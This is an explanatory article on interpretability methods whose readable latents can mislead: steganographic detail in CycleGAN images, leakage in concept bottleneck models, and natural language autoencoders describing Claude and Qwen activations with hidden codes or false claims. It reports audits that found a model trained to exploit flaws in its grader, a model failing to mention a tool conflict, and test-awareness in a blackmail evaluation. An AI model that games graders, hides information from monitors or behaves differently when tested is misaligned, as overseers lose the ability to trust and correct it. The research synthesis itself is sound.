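An SAE's latents are numbers, and researchers have to work out afterwards what each one stands for. In some other models the latents are already pictures, named concepts or sentences, but their apparent meaning can mislead. Training rewards any information that helps the readout produce the right output, and the readout doesn't have to use that information the way a person would.

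### Detail hidden in a translated picture

An early example came from CycleGAN, a 2017 method for translating between two kinds of images. Suppose that one network, $F$, turns an aerial photograph $x$ into a street map, and another, $G$, turns a street map $y$ into a photograph. Training rewards translations that look real and penalises the error after a round trip:

$$\|G(F(x)) - x\| + \|F(G(y)) - y\|$$

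In the first term, the translated map is the latent and $G$ is the readout. The map was meant to keep the photograph's content in a form that people recognise, but a street map doesn't show the colour of a roof, which $G$ needs to rebuild the photograph. Chu and colleagues, in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017), found that the network encodes such detail in the translated image as a faint high-frequency signal that people can barely see.

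An image has plenty of room for hidden information. A 256 by 256 pixel colour image contains 196,608 numbers. If changing each number by one brightness level is invisible, the image can hide one bit in each, or about 24 kilobytes in total, which is enough for a compressed photograph of the same dimensions.

*Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) later used CycleGAN to make artificial microscope images of cell nuclei, and removed the signal by filtering out very fine variation before the second network received each image. A separate network trained on the filtered images became better at outlining nuclei.

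### Concept scores that carry extra information

A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, first scores an input for concepts that people have chosen, such as whether a bird has a hooked beak. It then predicts a label, such as the species, from those scores alone. Accurate labels, like accurate reconstructions, don't show that the scores measure the concepts they are named for.

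Suppose two species both have hooked beaks. The first stage could give one species a score of 0.99 and the other 0.90. Both scores round to "yes", so both concept predictions are correct. But the second stage can distinguish the species by checking whether the score is above 0.95. The score then carries information about the species that is unrelated to beaks, which researchers call leakage. According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), Margeloiu and colleagues first demonstrated leakage in models that learn both stages together, and Mahinpei and colleagues then found it even when the first stage learns the concepts beforehand.

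*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly hurt performance. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of models with similar evaluation scores but different amounts of leakage.

A newer test retrains the model on shuffled concept labels, which carry no information about the image or its class. If the retrained model still predicts the class well, it must be passing class information through the concept scores by some other means. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used this test and a second one, and found no sign of leakage in its own design but strong leakage in an earlier design, LF-CBM.

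Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would block the code in the beak example, but it would also discard information that may be useful when the list of concepts is incomplete. Some models are designed to let extra information bypass the concepts, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that removing this information can greatly reduce their accuracy.

### An autoencoder that writes English

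In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method whose latents are short English texts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two modules, both of which start as copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into a description, and the reconstructor, which is the readout, turns the description back into an activation. One training step works as follows:

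1. Take the model's activation at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through, and scale it to length 1.
2. Insert it into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a word, and sample several descriptions of a few short paragraphs each.
3. Give each description to the reconstructor, which has no access to the original text or activation, and measure the squared error of its estimate.
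4. Adjust the reconstructor by ordinary regression to reduce the error. Adjust the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, so that it becomes more likely to write descriptions that led to small errors.

The group writes that this training of natural language autoencoders (NLAs) "does not explicitly incentivize NLA explanations to be interpretable or faithful." The explanations are readable mainly because both modules first learn from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was given pieces of text and asked to guess what a language model reading them would be thinking about. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style of those summaries. In some early runs without this initial stage, explained variance rose while the explanations became garbled.

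After learning from the summaries, the autoencoders explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%.

The starting summaries also affect how believable the descriptions are. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner started one autoencoder from deliberately implausible summaries. It ended up explaining 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a standard autoencoder, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one. Even 7.6% is low, which suggests that good reconstruction does not require many plausible claims.

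### More informative, but no more truthful

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tasks with known answers to test whether the descriptions became more informative. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. They note that a language model with access to the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the results show that the descriptions improved during training, but not that the method is needed for such tasks.

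Reconstruction and usefulness do not always improve together. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes 12 autoencoders trained on the open model Qwen3-8B for 500 steps each. Scores on all the tests improved during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model solved maths problems and when a passage of prose was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may have replaced details useful to an auditor with details more useful for reconstruction.

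The descriptions also contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the descriptions' claims about the input text and check them. Claims about the general theme were true most often, followed by claims about names, then claims about details such as quotations. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the text did not mention. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

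### Which activation, or what is in it?

A false description of an activation can reconstruct it well because the description only has to distinguish that activation from others. In *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, Chalnev gives the example of a text about Alice giving apples to Bob, which was described as being about Sarah giving away marbles. Yet when Chalnev rebuilt activations from their descriptions, the closest match among 1,000 activations was the original 95.7% of the time. Picking one item out of 1,000 takes only about ten bits of information, and a description can supply several of them by conveying that a girl gives away objects she has counted, even if it gets her name and the objects wrong.

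Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, divide descriptions into a part that identifies an activation and a part that explains what it does. In their example, a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and a description calls this state the model's decision to soften bad news. The listed words may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, a false explanation, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, is penalized only if it makes the reconstruction less accurate.

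Denamganaï measured the difference on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A language model wrote a true account of a conversation, then edited it into eight false ones by changing one or two claims, for example "trademark" to "copyright". A language-model judge had to pick out the true account using only the autoencoder's description. On Denamganaï's scale, 0% is the score with a description of an unrelated conversation, and 100% is a perfect score. The judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. When given the conversation itself, it scored 92% to 100%.

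Matching a description to the right conversation was much easier, with scores of 58% to 74% for Qwen, although those scores come from other automated judges. The descriptions therefore contained a lot of information about the conversation, but not enough to rule out a false account close to the truth.

### Separating meaning from code

Denamganaï also proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that the words have their ordinary meanings. The proof applies the earlier argument about changes of coordinates to texts instead of numbers. For instance, the verbalizer could swap "the user is Russian" and "the user is Spanish" wherever they occur, and the reconstructor could undo the swap. Every reconstruction would stay the same, but a human reader would get all of these users' nationalities wrong.

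Researchers have three main tests for such problems, and each can miss something.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Run by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the description but keep its meaning | Information hidden in wording, order or layout | False claims that serve as a code | Yes |
| Change a claim and see whether the rebuilt activation changes to match | Claims that the reconstruction ignores | Claims that move the activation but misdescribe its role | Partly, in two case studies |
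| Compare claims with the input text | False claims about the text | False claims about the model's reasoning | Yes |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Explained variance fell only slightly, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. Summarising the descriptions or removing their contradictions lowered explained variance much more, but these changes also remove content. Like the filter for CycleGAN images, rewording keeps what a person would notice and disrupts the rest. It would not expose the swap of Russian and Spanish, because "the user is Spanish" means the same thing in French.

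A second reconstructor that did not train with the verbalizer can help expose such a code. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained small autoencoders on artificial stories whose facts were all known. In all five standard runs, the reconstruction came to depend on false statements. For the facts affected, 53% to 89% of the statements mattered for the original reconstructor's output, but only 8% to 23% mattered for an independent one's. True statements continued to matter for both. Denamganaï swapped reconstructors in a similar way with the two released autoencoders and found signs of a private code in Gemma's but not in Qwen's. Even for Gemma, the code did not explain why true and false accounts were so hard to tell apart.

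Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The group changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then scaled the difference between the two rebuilt activations and added it to the model's real activation. When the scaling was strong enough, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some endings were odd.

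In a second case, the model had to give an odd number, but according to its instructions, even numbers earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common. The group takes this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may only have added the content "even numbers are penalised", which would affect the model whether or not the original state was a belief. The behaviour was also fragile, and the group could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

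These edits show only that a few chosen claims mattered. Dingeto edited 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from the released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder, one at a time, and only about 2% of the edits noticeably worsened the reconstruction. The reconstruction stayed accurate after paraphrasing but became much worse when Dingeto masked the content words, so it depended more on the general topic than on particular facts. The 2% is a lower bound, because when an activation was known to contain a topic, a related check detected it only 28% of the time. If the edits missed claims that mattered at the same rate, the true figure would still be only about 7%.

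Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted claims one at a time. On average, removing true claims harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the results were too noisy to tell whether a particular claim was true.

Checking the verbalizer's claims against the conversation is the most direct test, but it can't check what auditors most want to know. The conversation shows whether the user asked about trademarks, but it may contain no evidence of whether the model is trying to deceive the user.

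### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 confirmed

Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, and checked the main findings in other ways. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples. In this case, the descriptions led to a cause that anyone with access to the training data could confirm.

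In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it had worked out in advance, and an attribution graph, which traces how internal features influence an output, supported this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had registered the conflict, not that it had planned to deceive.

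It was harder to check whether the model suspected it was being tested. The researchers read descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description indicated this suspicion. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, but more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the share of flagged transcripts, and strengthening or weakening the model's internal signal for being tested moved that share in the expected direction.

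These checks show that the descriptions track something that differs between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld object that this could be the artificial style of test prompts rather than a belief about being tested. Their objection seems right, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves recommend using the rate only for comparisons.

### Descriptions as leads

A description with many errors can still be useful if it suggests something true that an auditor would not have thought of. But it may contain nothing new. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, which studies related models that answer questions about activations, found that many apparent successes came from "text inversion", in which the model infers the nearby text and paraphrases it.

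Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide strong evidence that verbalizers' descriptions can contain information from a model's activations that is absent from the input text. They trained copies of four language models to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it, then used verbalizers made for the original models to describe the copies' activations. Where the input text was identical for all three words, the descriptions named the right word at 12% to 25% of tokens and either wrong word at no more than 2.8%. The text could not have revealed which word was right, so the information must have come from the activations.

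Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B could usually judge a writer's age group, native language or historical period better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so the descriptions' advantage may disappear when a more capable model reads the same text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method in a full investigation, asking an AI agent to audit a model that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers. Using the method's descriptions, the agent could find the root cause of this behavior without access to the training data. SAEs did not reliably help. The verbalizer had started as a copy of the audited model, so its descriptions may have reflected training documents it had memorized as well as the activations. This matters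 little to an auditor looking for leads, because the lead was correct.

Training can also make the descriptions more accurate. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims and penalized false ones during a final 50 steps. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. But when they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged.

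Šekrst and Geld argue that the usual advice, to treat descriptions as hypotheses and check them, fails in the most important cases because nobody has an independent record of a model's hidden goals. But researchers can check some claims about a model's reasoning. For example, they can test whether a hint caused an answer by removing the hint and running the model again. Denamganaï did this and found that a simple linear classifier could detect the hint's influence in the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing, whose descriptions also improved little on a similar test, suspect that the activations hold little of this information, but Denamganaï's classifier result suggests otherwise, at least for the two models in that study.

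A description that does not mention a problem is therefore weak evidence that the problem is absent. One of Anthropic's tests gave Claude Opus 4.6 an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, and the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. The descriptions revealed this suspicion less often than the model's own words did, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer. But the descriptions did not mention the suspicion even right next to the words that stated it.
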